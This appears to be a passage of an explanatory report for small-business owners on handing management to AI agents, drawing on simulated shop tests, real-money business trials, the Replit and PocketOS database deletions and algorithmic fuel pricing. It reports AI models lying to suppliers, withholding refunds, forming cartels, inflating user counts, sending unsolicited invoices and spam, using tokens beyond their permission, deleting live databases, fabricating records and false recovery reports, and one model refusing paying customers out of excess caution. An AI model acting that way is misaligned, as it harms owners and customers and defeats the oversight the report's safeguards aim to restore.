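| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
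| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about a refund and to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The model with the highest balance never lied, so an AI manager does not have to cheat to do well. GPT-5.5, which had the lowest balance, also quoted its prices honestly, but every model between them lied to someone. An owner who knew only the balances could not have identified the honest models. If she had used the balances to choose between GPT-5.5 and any model except the top one, she would have chosen a model that lied.

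### Two managers with the same profit

Suppose the pet shop receives a bad batch of dog food in March, and 30 customers ask for their $20 back. Manager A refunds them all, while Manager B tells them the refunds are on their way and pays nobody. Both managers would show the owner a profit of $3,000 at the end of the month.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| March profit before refunds | $3,600 | $3,000 |
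| Refunds paid | $600 | $0 |
| March profit the owner sees | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Chargebacks and fees, April to June | $0 | $420 |
| Profit lost over the next year as customers leave | $0 | $600 |

Manager A made $600 more from trading than Manager B, but B made up the difference with money that belongs to customers. If the two had traded equally well, B would have finished March $600 ahead, and an owner who tried each for a month and kept the more profitable one would have chosen the manager that cheated.

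The later rows assume that twelve of the customers ask their bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback) and that ten regulars, each worth $60 a year in profit, shop elsewhere. Each chargeback costs the shop the $20 plus a $15 fee. Together, these losses come to $1,020, compared with the $600 Manager B saved.

More generally, withholding a refund of R dollars loses money in the long run only if

c × (R + F) + d × V > R

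where c is the share of customers who win a chargeback, F is the fee, d is the share who leave for good and V is the future profit from each of them. In the pet shop the left side is $34 and R is $20, so cheating eventually shows up as lower profit. For a $2.50 drink sold to a tourist, hardly anyone will bother with a chargeback and there is no repeat business to lose. The left side is then close to zero, and even a patient owner who watched her profits for years would find nothing wrong.

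The pet shop's owner may find out within days if customers complain at the counter, but she may never hear from them if they write to the shop's inbox. Bad reviews might appear within a few weeks. Chargebacks can take months, because customers usually wait for the promised refund first and card companies give them a long time to dispute a charge. The owner should have the payment company send chargeback notices to her own address.

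She could find out sooner from the refund total on the payment company's monthly statement, which is an independent record. TechRepublic reports that across six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. That is about $1.40 and $109 per simulated year, even though their final balances were within a few hundred dollars of each other.

A low refund total may only mean that the goods were fine, so the owner needs to compare it with something, such as her own refunds from last year. She could also have a friend buy a bag of dog food, complain about it and see whether the money comes back.

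No such figure exists for lies to suppliers. A wholesaler that discovers a rival quote was made up may raise its prices or stop answering emails, and the owner might blame either on bad luck. Stock that the shop never paid for is easier to notice, because whoever unpacks the boxes can check them against the invoice.

### Did the models know that nobody was real?

The models often realised that they were in a simulation. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 did, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work, so perhaps these results show only how AI models play games.

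This objection is reasonable, and it means the simulation's rate of misconduct is a poor estimate of the rate in a real shop. But the models' awareness could also have made them behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a price agreement because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought it was usually worried about punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give ethical reasons. A model that behaves well because it expects a penalty might behave worse for an owner who never checks.

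An AI manager also cannot reliably tell a real shop from a simulated one, because in both it receives text about orders, balances and angry customers. It could mistake real customers for imaginary ones, since Claudius became convinced of stranger things while dealing with real people. If an AI manager will cheat whenever it decides that the customers are imaginary, an owner depends on it never making that mistake about hers.

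Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an act is than on how easily someone could detect it, though it warns against reading too much into one test. If that is right, the misconduct the model does commit would be the kind an owner is least likely to see.

### Did the instruction ask for it?

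A human manager told to do "whatever it takes" would not normally conclude that fraud was allowed, but might well conclude that the boss didn't want to hear ethical objections. The wording surely had some effect. Yet GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, and Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion while competing for money, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal.

Claudius also had a system prompt with instructions to make profits and a threat of bankruptcy, but it gave away tungsten cubes. An owner who has lost money through a manager like that may well write a sterner prompt. With a newer model, the same prompt could produce a manager that never pays a refund.

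An AI model can overreach without being told to be ruthless. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes a separate test in which researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a change to a software project without giving it the necessary login. The model found another user's access token and used it without permission, though nobody had mentioned profit.

The objection does suggest a precaution, which is to write more specific instructions. Many owners would naturally write "maximise profit", which leaves out everything they take for granted in a decent employee. They can add that the AI manager must pay valid refunds within a set number of days, must not make false claims to suppliers, and must not discuss prices with competitors. TechRepublic cites a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every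 model tested. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Andon Labs let models run businesses with real money and customers in late 2026, its own rules required easy refunds.

Even with a better prompt, the model may weigh the owner's instructions against other text, including text it writes itself. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which an owner would not have found by rereading her system prompt. The saved notes are usually far shorter than the activity log, and searching them for "refund" and "supplier" takes a few minutes.

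## AI models given real bank accounts and businesses to run

In three tests from the second half of 2026, AI models received real money and had to find real customers. A simulated vending machine, by contrast, comes with customers, and a sensible price is usually enough to sell them a can of soda. No model made a profit in any of the 23 attempts. When nobody bought anything, the models' responses ranged from billing strangers to doing almost nothing, and an owner would have learned about some of this very late.

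### One phone app for 24 hours

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first test, from July. The lab put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it nicknamed Saul, in charge of GutCheck, a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The app was already in Apple's App Store and had 61 users. Saul got an unlocked computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a virtual card with another $100. Software kept sending it the message "continue" so it would work for 24 hours without a break.

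The lab summarises its instruction as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The full version was much harsher, according to *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), a report for the Chinese edition of the software news site InfoQ. The lab told Saul that this was the company's final review, and that the lab would close the company and sell its assets unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly. Neither unspent money nor results after the deadline would count.

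Saul first checked the cash, the users and the revenue. It found parts of the app to improve, but decided its time was better spent attracting users. It couldn't reach any, because its browser tools kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, a site where companies launch new products, and login errors stopped it from buying adverts from Apple and Meta.

Saul tried to buy users by ordering 50 iPhone testers for $99.50 from TestFi, a user-testing service, and setting up the campaign to encourage them to pay for the app. This is the clearest deception in the test, because the paid testers would have appeared as new customers in the company's figures. One card didn't work and Saul logged in to the other with the wrong email address, so it spent three hours persuading TestFi by email to take a bank transfer. The 24 hours ran out as TestFi was preparing to send the app to the testers.

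Saul also sent a flood of emails to people who had signed up to try the app through TestFlight, Apple's service for early versions. But it asked Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for patients, for permission to promote GutCheck on the group's forum. He agreed, and when a check for bots blocked Saul, he posted the message himself. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending at zero. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

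An owner could have seen the price changes in the App Store within hours. She would have found out about the emails later, because annoyed recipients would normally reply to Saul. Her bank would have shown the $99.50 payment the same day, but a bill from a user-testing company looks like sensible market research. If the testers had arrived in time, the user count would have risen from 66 to 116, and she might well have been pleased. She would have learned the truth weeks later, when most of the new users had stopped opening the app.

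### Where the $447 went

Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447. Saul's cash fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, so the testers account for all the money that left its accounts. The other $347.50 is presumably the cost of computing. An owner who watched only the bank balance would have seen less than a quarter of the loss.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The model rereads its accumulated text at every turn, so the cost of reading is

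cost = turns × tokens per turn × price per token

Saul read 320.7 million tokens and made 1,129 tool requests. That is about 284,000 tokens for each request, or roughly two novels.

OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a price page from a company that resells access to AI models, lists $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If the pet shop's AI manager took 120 turns a day at those prices and read 50,000 tokens each time, reading alone would cost $15 a day, or $450 a month. If old emails and notes increased the text to Saul's 284,000 tokens, the same 120 turns would cost about $85 a day, or $2,560 a month. Providers usually discount text that repeats from one turn to the next, so the real bills should be lower, but they would still grow as the text got longer. A bigger context window might have helped Mona remember its napkin orders, but the café would have paid for the extra text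 on every turn.

The owner may go a month without seeing the cost of running the AI manager, because it appears on the AI provider's bill and not in the till or on a supplier's invoice. She can ask the provider for a hard monthly spending cap, but the AI manager may stop halfway through an order when it reaches the cap.

### Seven models and $12,431 in invoices

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the lab's second test, in August. The lab gave each of seven models 72 hours, $300, a computer, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payment service. This time the models had to invent their own businesses. The lab told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

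The models sent 2,797 emails between them but found no customers. Their adverts appeared 76 times and brought in few, if any, of their 11 genuine visitors. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service called CodeProbe, which checked software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for faults. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until it reached its email provider's limit. It then bought a subscription to another provider, Mailjet, and sent 113 more emails before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account. Next it turned to Stripe, because Stripe emails invoices to customers itself. Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that billing people who had received a free report for a deeper one was "a legitimate sales action".

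Qwen sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350, each for between $49 and $599, for work that nobody had ordered and it had not done. Grok had also reached an email limit and sent another $81 in invoices in the same way, for a combined total of $12,431.

Grok's main business was ApplyBoost, a service that rewrote CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on Hacker News and sent them offers. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

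The email providers reacted first, but their limits worked only for email. Qwen and Grok treated a limit on contacting strangers as a technical delivery problem and looked for another way to reach them. An owner who caps outgoing emails should therefore also restrict invoices, for example by letting the AI manager take payments through Stripe but not send invoices.

Whether a provider's warning reaches the owner depends on who opened the account. Qwen had bought the Mailjet subscription, so a notice about the block would probably have gone to Qwen. Bottleneck Labs, which was watching a 72-hour test, found out from recipients who complained, then stopped both models and cancelled the invoices. In the pet shop, complaints about spam would go to the inbox that the AI manager reads, and the owner might first hear about the emails days later, from a stranger on a public forum. If she had opened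 the Stripe account herself, with notices going to her own address, she could have learned of the first invoice within minutes.

The owner would be worse off if somebody paid one of Qwen's invoices. They averaged $247, which a busy company might pay without asking who had ordered the work. The owner would first see a sale, and the chargeback might follow months later. Grok's $5 poses a similar problem on a small scale. Stripe's records are independent, but Grok could still create a genuine entry by paying itself. To spot a false sale like this, the owner would have to match it to a charge on the business's own card.

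AI agents also send unwanted offers outside tests. Heute's *KI-Bots nerven mit Jobanfragen per Spam*, an Austrian news story, describes thousands of autonomous agents filling social media inboxes with offers of paid services.

Most of the other models caused less trouble, partly because almost every model paused itself for most of the 72 hours. Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in one stretch. Pausing can be reasonable while a model waits for replies, and it saves on computing. But a paused AI manager does nothing that people would complain about, so the owner gets no warning until a customer asks why nobody has answered. She could set her email software to alert her when a customer's message has gone unanswered for a day.

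Even though the models spent a lot of time idle, the computing for their reading and writing cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 that the businesses themselves spent on adverts, subscriptions and everything else.

### Fifteen businesses in December

Andon Labs started a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses, 15 in total, for 77 hours on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account, a website, an email address and the ability to create sub-agents.

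Faisal reports that the models had to follow four rules. They could not contact strangers uninvited, and they had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Costs, without computing | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
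| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |

Fable took in $316 selling energy-code reports to builders who needed permits, and $338 selling funeral programmes. The funeral programme business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses but also the biggest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $841. An owner who compared the businesses by sales would have thought it was the best one.

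All 12 sales came through Google adverts. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, so its 11 sales took about 650 clicks. A typical business run by people converts about 4%, which would have produced 26 sales from the same clicks, worth about $1,640 at Fable's average price of $63. That would nearly have covered Fable's costs of $1,711, although filling the extra orders would have added to those costs. Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable's figures support this if computing costs are excluded.

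Andon Labs did not publish the cost of computing. At about $400 per business, the average per model in Bottleneck Labs' August test, the total would have been about $6,000, more than twice the $2,742 that the 15 businesses lost. This is only a rough estimate because the models and prices were different.

### Winning by doing almost nothing

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent just $65 per business on adverts and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, as well as a Santa actor who was available in time. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Andon Labs also said this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

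Astra could hardly have had much data. If a click costs $2, then $65 buys about 32 clicks. Even a business that converts 4% of them has a chance of

(1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 27%

of making no sale. More than a quarter of perfectly good business ideas would look like failures after that much advertising.

The scoring also favoured caution, since a model that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three. A real shop still has expenses when it does nothing. If the pet shop pays $400 a day in rent and wages, 77 hours without sales would cost it about $1,280. The inaction is more striking because Astra's predecessor leads Andon Labs' simulated vending benchmark, where the model doesn't have to attract customers.

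Yet Astra gave the clearest warning in any of the three tests by filing 21 requests for human help, or about four per business over three days. Faisal writes that the test allowed no human help, but an owner could have dealt with that many requests in a few minutes a day. She might even be glad that the AI manager would not accept legal terms for her. But if the requests go to a page she opens only once a week, they could hold up the business until she reads them.

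Neon had the opposite fault. It completed tasks that the other two passed to a person, and it twice entered an invented birth date on a sign-up form. Fable refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it didn't have yet.

An owner would hear about a broken promise from the customer, probably within a day or two. A wrong birth date on an account application could go unnoticed for months, until the service asked for proof of identity and perhaps froze the account with the shop's money in it. By then the owner, who may be legally responsible for the application, would have trouble explaining the error. She can avoid this by personally opening any accounts that require identification.

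### How far the instructions explain the conduct

| | July | August | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | More revenue and users | As much money as possible | The most profit |
| Threat | Closure of the company | None in the published short version | None reported |
| Unspent money | Worth nothing | Not mentioned in the short version | Counts towards the result |
| Uninvited messages | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
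| Conduct | Ordered paying testers, mass emails | False invoices, spam, long sleeps | Invented birth dates, rash promises, inaction |

The rules about money fit the conduct well. Saul had one day to spend money that would soon be worthless, and spent it on something that would look like growth. In December, every unspent dollar counted, and Astra kept most of its money. 褚 writes that some readers compared the July results to a department spending the rest of its budget to avoid losing it next year. Another reader objected that pressure doesn't excuse deception, because Saul could have reported that it couldn't reach the goal.

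That objection is right about what an owner should expect from a manager. But she could easily write Saul's instructions herself without meaning to test anything. If her shop will close in January unless sales improve, she may say so in the system prompt.

The threat of closure can't be the whole explanation, because the August models sent far more spam and invoiced strangers, apparently without any threat. They may still have been threatened, since the short version of the July instruction had left the threats out. The ban on uninvited messages probably helped in December, when neither Andon Labs nor Faisal reported any spam or false invoices, but the December models were also newer. Separating the two explanations would require running the same model with and without the ban.

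Models given the same instructions behaved very differently, so the instructions can't explain the difference. In August Qwen billed strangers while Muse stayed idle, and in December Neon made up a birth date while Fable refused to. GPT-5.6 Sol had a poor record before Saul opened a bank account. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests at a higher rate than any other public model it had examined, though it added that prompts also affect such rates. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, so the post is unlikely to be unfair to the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

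The same model took part in the August test, where it offered to repair companies' web pages. It sent 20 unsolicited messages, got no replies and tried other ways to attract attention. This looks milder than the flood of emails in July, which would fit with the harsher instructions having made things worse, but the comparison is between two runs with different businesses.

### Few runs, and testers with something to gain

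Bottleneck Labs reports only one run for each model, and its own equipment caused some of the failures. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken in July, and the lab had not tested for that. Saul also lost three hours when its web browser used up the computer's memory. Few people could increase an app's revenue in 24 hours either, and the lab had no human contestant for comparison. 褚 quotes critics who called the July test an advertisement. They also pointed out that the lab had set no spending threshold, no limit on emails and no confirmation step for price changes, all of which an ordinary owner could ask for.

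MMM-Bench gave each model five businesses, too few for a reliable ranking. Same Day Funeral Programs accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and without it Fable's average would be $128. The gap between Astra and Fable could easily be luck. Neon's larger losses are harder to attribute to chance, since four of its five businesses lost more than any of Astra's. Timing also matters, because early December suits a business that sells messages from Santa but may not suit one that sells drawings.

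Both testers stand to gain from attention. Bottleneck Labs placed a newsletter sign-up form directly below its account of the false invoices. Latent Space notes that Andon Labs had a role in Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Andon Labs also runs Pion, so it benefits if businesses without human managers seem nearly ready. In June, Lukas Petersson told Fortune that AI agents were already hiring staff and managing supply chains in real companies.

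Those interests could affect which incidents the testers highlight, but they don't make the losses doubtful. Andon Labs reported losses at all 15 of its businesses. Bottleneck Labs released the full activity logs of its seven August runs, including 27,053 tool requests, so anyone with enough time can check what Qwen wrote before it sent the first invoice.

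## Coding agents that deleted company records

Bottleneck Labs could cancel Qwen's invoices because nobody had paid them, but a deleted customer list is harder to put right. In July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the live databases of two small companies while working on the companies' software, and both founders at first feared that they had lost records for good. Like an AI manager, each agent had instructions, a login and the power to change records, though neither was managing a business.

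A coding agent is a language model in the same kind of loop as an AI manager, with tools for editing files and running commands. A production database holds a business's live records, such as customer details and bookings. Programmers normally test changes on a separate copy so that mistakes don't affect the live records.

Regular checks are little help against irreversible actions. A weekly check limits the damage from a pricing error that loses $40 a day, but a deletion does all its damage at once. The owner has to prevent it or keep a copy of the records elsewhere.

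### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was building a database of business contacts on Replit, a service that creates apps from plain-English instructions. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, apparently chosen over Opus 4 because of cost and performance.

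Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent's file of standing instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". But the agent could still write to the live database, because Replit then used a single database for testing and live use. In its account of the incident, SaaStr asks whether this was its fault and says it never imagined that testing and live use would share a database.

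On 18 July, the ninth day of the project, the agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent's first explanation, that "something happened" after Lemkin's last login that cleared the data. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent said it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database and had run a command without permission. The command normally changes a database's structure to match the app's code. Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies had disappeared.

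The second explanation is a little odd, because the command can't have emptied a database that was already empty. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. But Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't tell what the agent was trying to do.

Two days later Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze on a service like Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes him complaining that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

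### Invented people and a false report about recovery

The agent had also made up a database of 4,000 fictional people and produced a report that falsely said almost all systems were working. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* later said the fabricated data covered up bugs. This is more plausible than SFist's (2025) description of the data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, because Lemkin was already complaining on 17 July about fake data, fake reports and false statements about tests, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

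Fake customers are dangerous because a full database looks healthy. An owner who only counted the records might even be pleased to find 4,000 people in it. She would do better to pick some at random and look for them in an independent record, such as card payments. If a fifth of the records are fake, the chance that ten random picks include at least one fake is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

After the deletion, Lemkin asked about recovering the data. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, that there were no automatic backups, and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway on 19 July, and it worked.

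Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The correct answer was also public. The Stack found it in Replit's quick-start guide, and Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, had advertised that each checkpoint saved both code and data. Lemkin probably should have read the manual, as The Stack suggests, but few people would expect Replit's own agent to be wrong about how the product works.

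This false report gave terrible news, whereas in most of those at the vending machines, agents invented evidence that would satisfy whoever was asking. An admission of guilt also tends to sound honest. The agent may have been agreeing with an angry user's view of the disaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying it had "destroyed months of work", although the project was nine days old. At Lemkin's request, it also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

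SaaStr says the claim about recovery nearly stopped it from getting the data back. An owner who believed such a claim might start retyping her customer list from old receipts, or cancel the account that held the only good copy. After a serious error, she should stop the agent and ask the vendor's support staff what they can restore.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of the company's production data to 24 April 2026. Founder Jer Crane described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He had been using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, which had set a record on Vending-Bench 2 two months earlier.

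The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when a login failed to match. Its fix was to delete a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an API token, a long password that lets software give commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also worked for everything else in the account.

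The agent sent one command to delete the volume that held the live database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession, and the agent's account of the error matches what Railway later published. But the agent wrote the reply after the deletion, in response to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

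On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails, which the agent could not access. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

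Railway did recover the data, according to a 27 April post by Crane that Tom's Hardware quotes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. At both companies, the first information about recovery was too pessimistic, and at PocketOS some of it came from Railway's own screen, where the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

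### An instruction is not a hard limit

Lemkin says he warned the Replit agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says the warnings were about the freeze, while The Register links them to the fictional people. Either way, repeating them did not limit what the agent could do to the database, which carries out any command the agent's login allows.

The PocketOS agent also had written rules. The rule it quoted in its confession banned destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a storage volume at a hosting company. A sensible employee would have seen that the same reasoning applied. An owner can't list every destructive command in advance, and she shouldn't have to rely on an AI model to fill in the rest correctly.

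Even an advertised restriction can fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case involving Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug.

An owner can usually tell an instruction from a hard limit by checking whether anything other than the model itself would block the action. For example, a pet shop's system prompt might include a rule against deleting customers. If the customer software would still accept a delete command from the AI manager's account, the rule is only an instruction. The owner can test this by creating a fake customer, logging in with the AI manager's account and trying to delete the customer herself. Asking the AI manager to do it is a weaker test, because a refusal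 may only show that the model followed the prompt that day.

### Keys that open too much

Crane's token was a separate failure, because an agent that wrongly decides to delete a database can't do so without a token that allows it. Opus 4.6 had already used a stranger's access token without permission in the software test described earlier, so its search for one here was not a complete surprise.

Crane complains that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the setup steps didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. The reply is fair, but those limits apparently control only which project a token can access, not what it can do there. A token for changing PocketOS's live web addresses would need access to the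 live project, where it might still have been able to delete the database.

A pet-shop owner has no API tokens for an agent to find, but she has given the AI manager access to her inbox. Most business accounts let anyone who can read the owner's email reset the password. The AI manager could therefore get into the payroll service, the shop's website and the booking system, even if she never meant to give it access. To prevent this, she can have those accounts send reset links to an email address the AI manager can't read, and require a code from her own phone at each login.

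### Backups that outlast the mistake

An owner with a good backup can restore deleted records, except for changes made after the last surviving copy. If she backs up nightly, she loses at most a day of records. The backup has to be stored where the AI manager's login has no access, or one command may delete both the records and the backup.

It also has to last until somebody notices. If the owner takes D days to discover a fault, and each copy survives for R days, she can be sure of a clean copy only if

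R > D

with about a day to spare if she makes copies nightly. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. If an agent deletes a shop's records at 5 p.m. on Friday and the owner doesn't look until Monday morning, that window has already closed.

Subtler damage takes longer to find. Another of SaaStr's AI-built apps estimates what a company is worth. A rounding error made its valuations of deals under $5 million wrong by 37%, and took three weeks to catch. If an AI manager introduced a similar error into stored prices or stock counts, a business with only a week of backups would have only bad copies left by the time it found the error. Keeping one copy a month for a year uses little storage and solves most of this problem.

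Another 2026 deletion shows that an agent can delete records without breaking any rule. Fortune (2026) reports that a software agent erased an online course site's live database, which held years of data. The site's owner, Grigorev, had made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so the agent could no longer tell the real system from duplicates it was supposed to clean up. Amazon's cloud support staff helped him restore the data. Grigorev said he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

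### What the vendors changed, and whose fault it was

| | At the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's live database | The agent could change it | The agent can only read it |
| Deleting a Railway volume by software command | Took effect at once | Reversible for 48 hours |
| The volume's ordinary backups at Railway | Disappeared from view with it | Railway delays their deletion too |

Replit also promised Lemkin a refund and introduced a mode for discussing plans without the agent changing anything. Separating the databases is the most important change, because protecting the live data no longer depends on the agent following instructions. Some risk remains when the owner publishes a new version of her app. According to Replit's current documentation, publishing applies the agent's changes to the structure of the live database, once the owner has seen a warning and approved them. If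 the agent has renamed a column and the owner doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost. A florist who built her own ordering app may not know whether the change is a rename.

Critics said both founders had only themselves to blame. The Stack wrote that "production" was a grand term for the database of Lemkin's pet project, and he conceded that it was a demo app, though with real data. He also had no manual backups. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer wrote that others would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key "in a random file like this guy did".

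Those criticisms are partly fair, since a careful engineer would have avoided several of these mistakes. But Replit advertised to people who can't program, and called itself the safest place for this kind of work. Railway knew about the gap in its protection before it affected PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a help request about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the company's website. Railway closed the gap after Crane's post spread widely.

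### Could an ordinary owner have known?

Crane builds software for a living but did not know what his token could do, so a nontechnical owner could hardly have found out alone. Lemkin could have read about the rollback in the guide, but the shared database was much harder to discover.

The car rental firms most resemble the pet shop's owner. They had not given an AI agent access to anything, and may not have known that their software supplier used one. They could not have prevented the deletion by changing their settings. But a firm that saved the coming week's bookings to its own computer every evening could still have handed over the cars on Saturday morning.

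An owner can also ask her supplier what she would have left if all her records disappeared tonight, and who could restore them if they had been deleted through the supplier's own login. She should then ask to see a restored copy and look up a few of last week's orders in it, because a supplier that has never tried to restore a backup doesn't know whether it works.

Lemkin continued to use AI agents, and by 2026 one was drafting SaaStr's invitations to investors. But he kept more than ten years of SaaStr's articles on its old website, where the Replit agent can't touch them.

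## Delegated pricing: petrol stations, landlords and higher prices

An owner will probably notice by the next morning if her customer list disappears. But if software slowly raises her prices and customers keep paying, her accounts improve and she has no reason to look for a fault. The best evidence that this happens in real businesses comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software in 2017. The software only set fuel prices, which is much less than an AI manager does, but the owners had still handed over that decision.

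### Higher margins at German petrol stations

Since 2013 German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which shares the data with apps that help drivers find cheap fuel. The data include every price, but not whether a person or a program chose it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. For each station, the researchers looked for the week in which each of four habits changed most sharply:

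1. how many times a day the station changed its price
2. how quickly it reacted to competitors' price changes
3. how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
4. how it responded to local weather

A station might change one of these habits for many reasons, such as a new manager, so the researchers counted it as an adopter only if at least two changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available in Germany.

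Stations that buy new software may be better run, which would raise their margins anyway. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for software, and that decision should have little to do with how good any one station's manager is.

| Stations that adopted | Change in margin |
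|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up about 15% |
| No local competitor | No increase |
| One or two local competitors, not all using software | No increase |
| One or two local competitors, all using software | Up 30% to 40% |

The last figure is the least certain. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40%, but a year later the marketing research institute MSI put it at 30% in its notice of a talk by Ershov.

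A 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues gives a rough idea of the money involved, although its estimates differ from the later ones. Where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, which would earn a station selling two million litres a year an extra €64,000. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for 50 litres, which is too little for most people to complain about.

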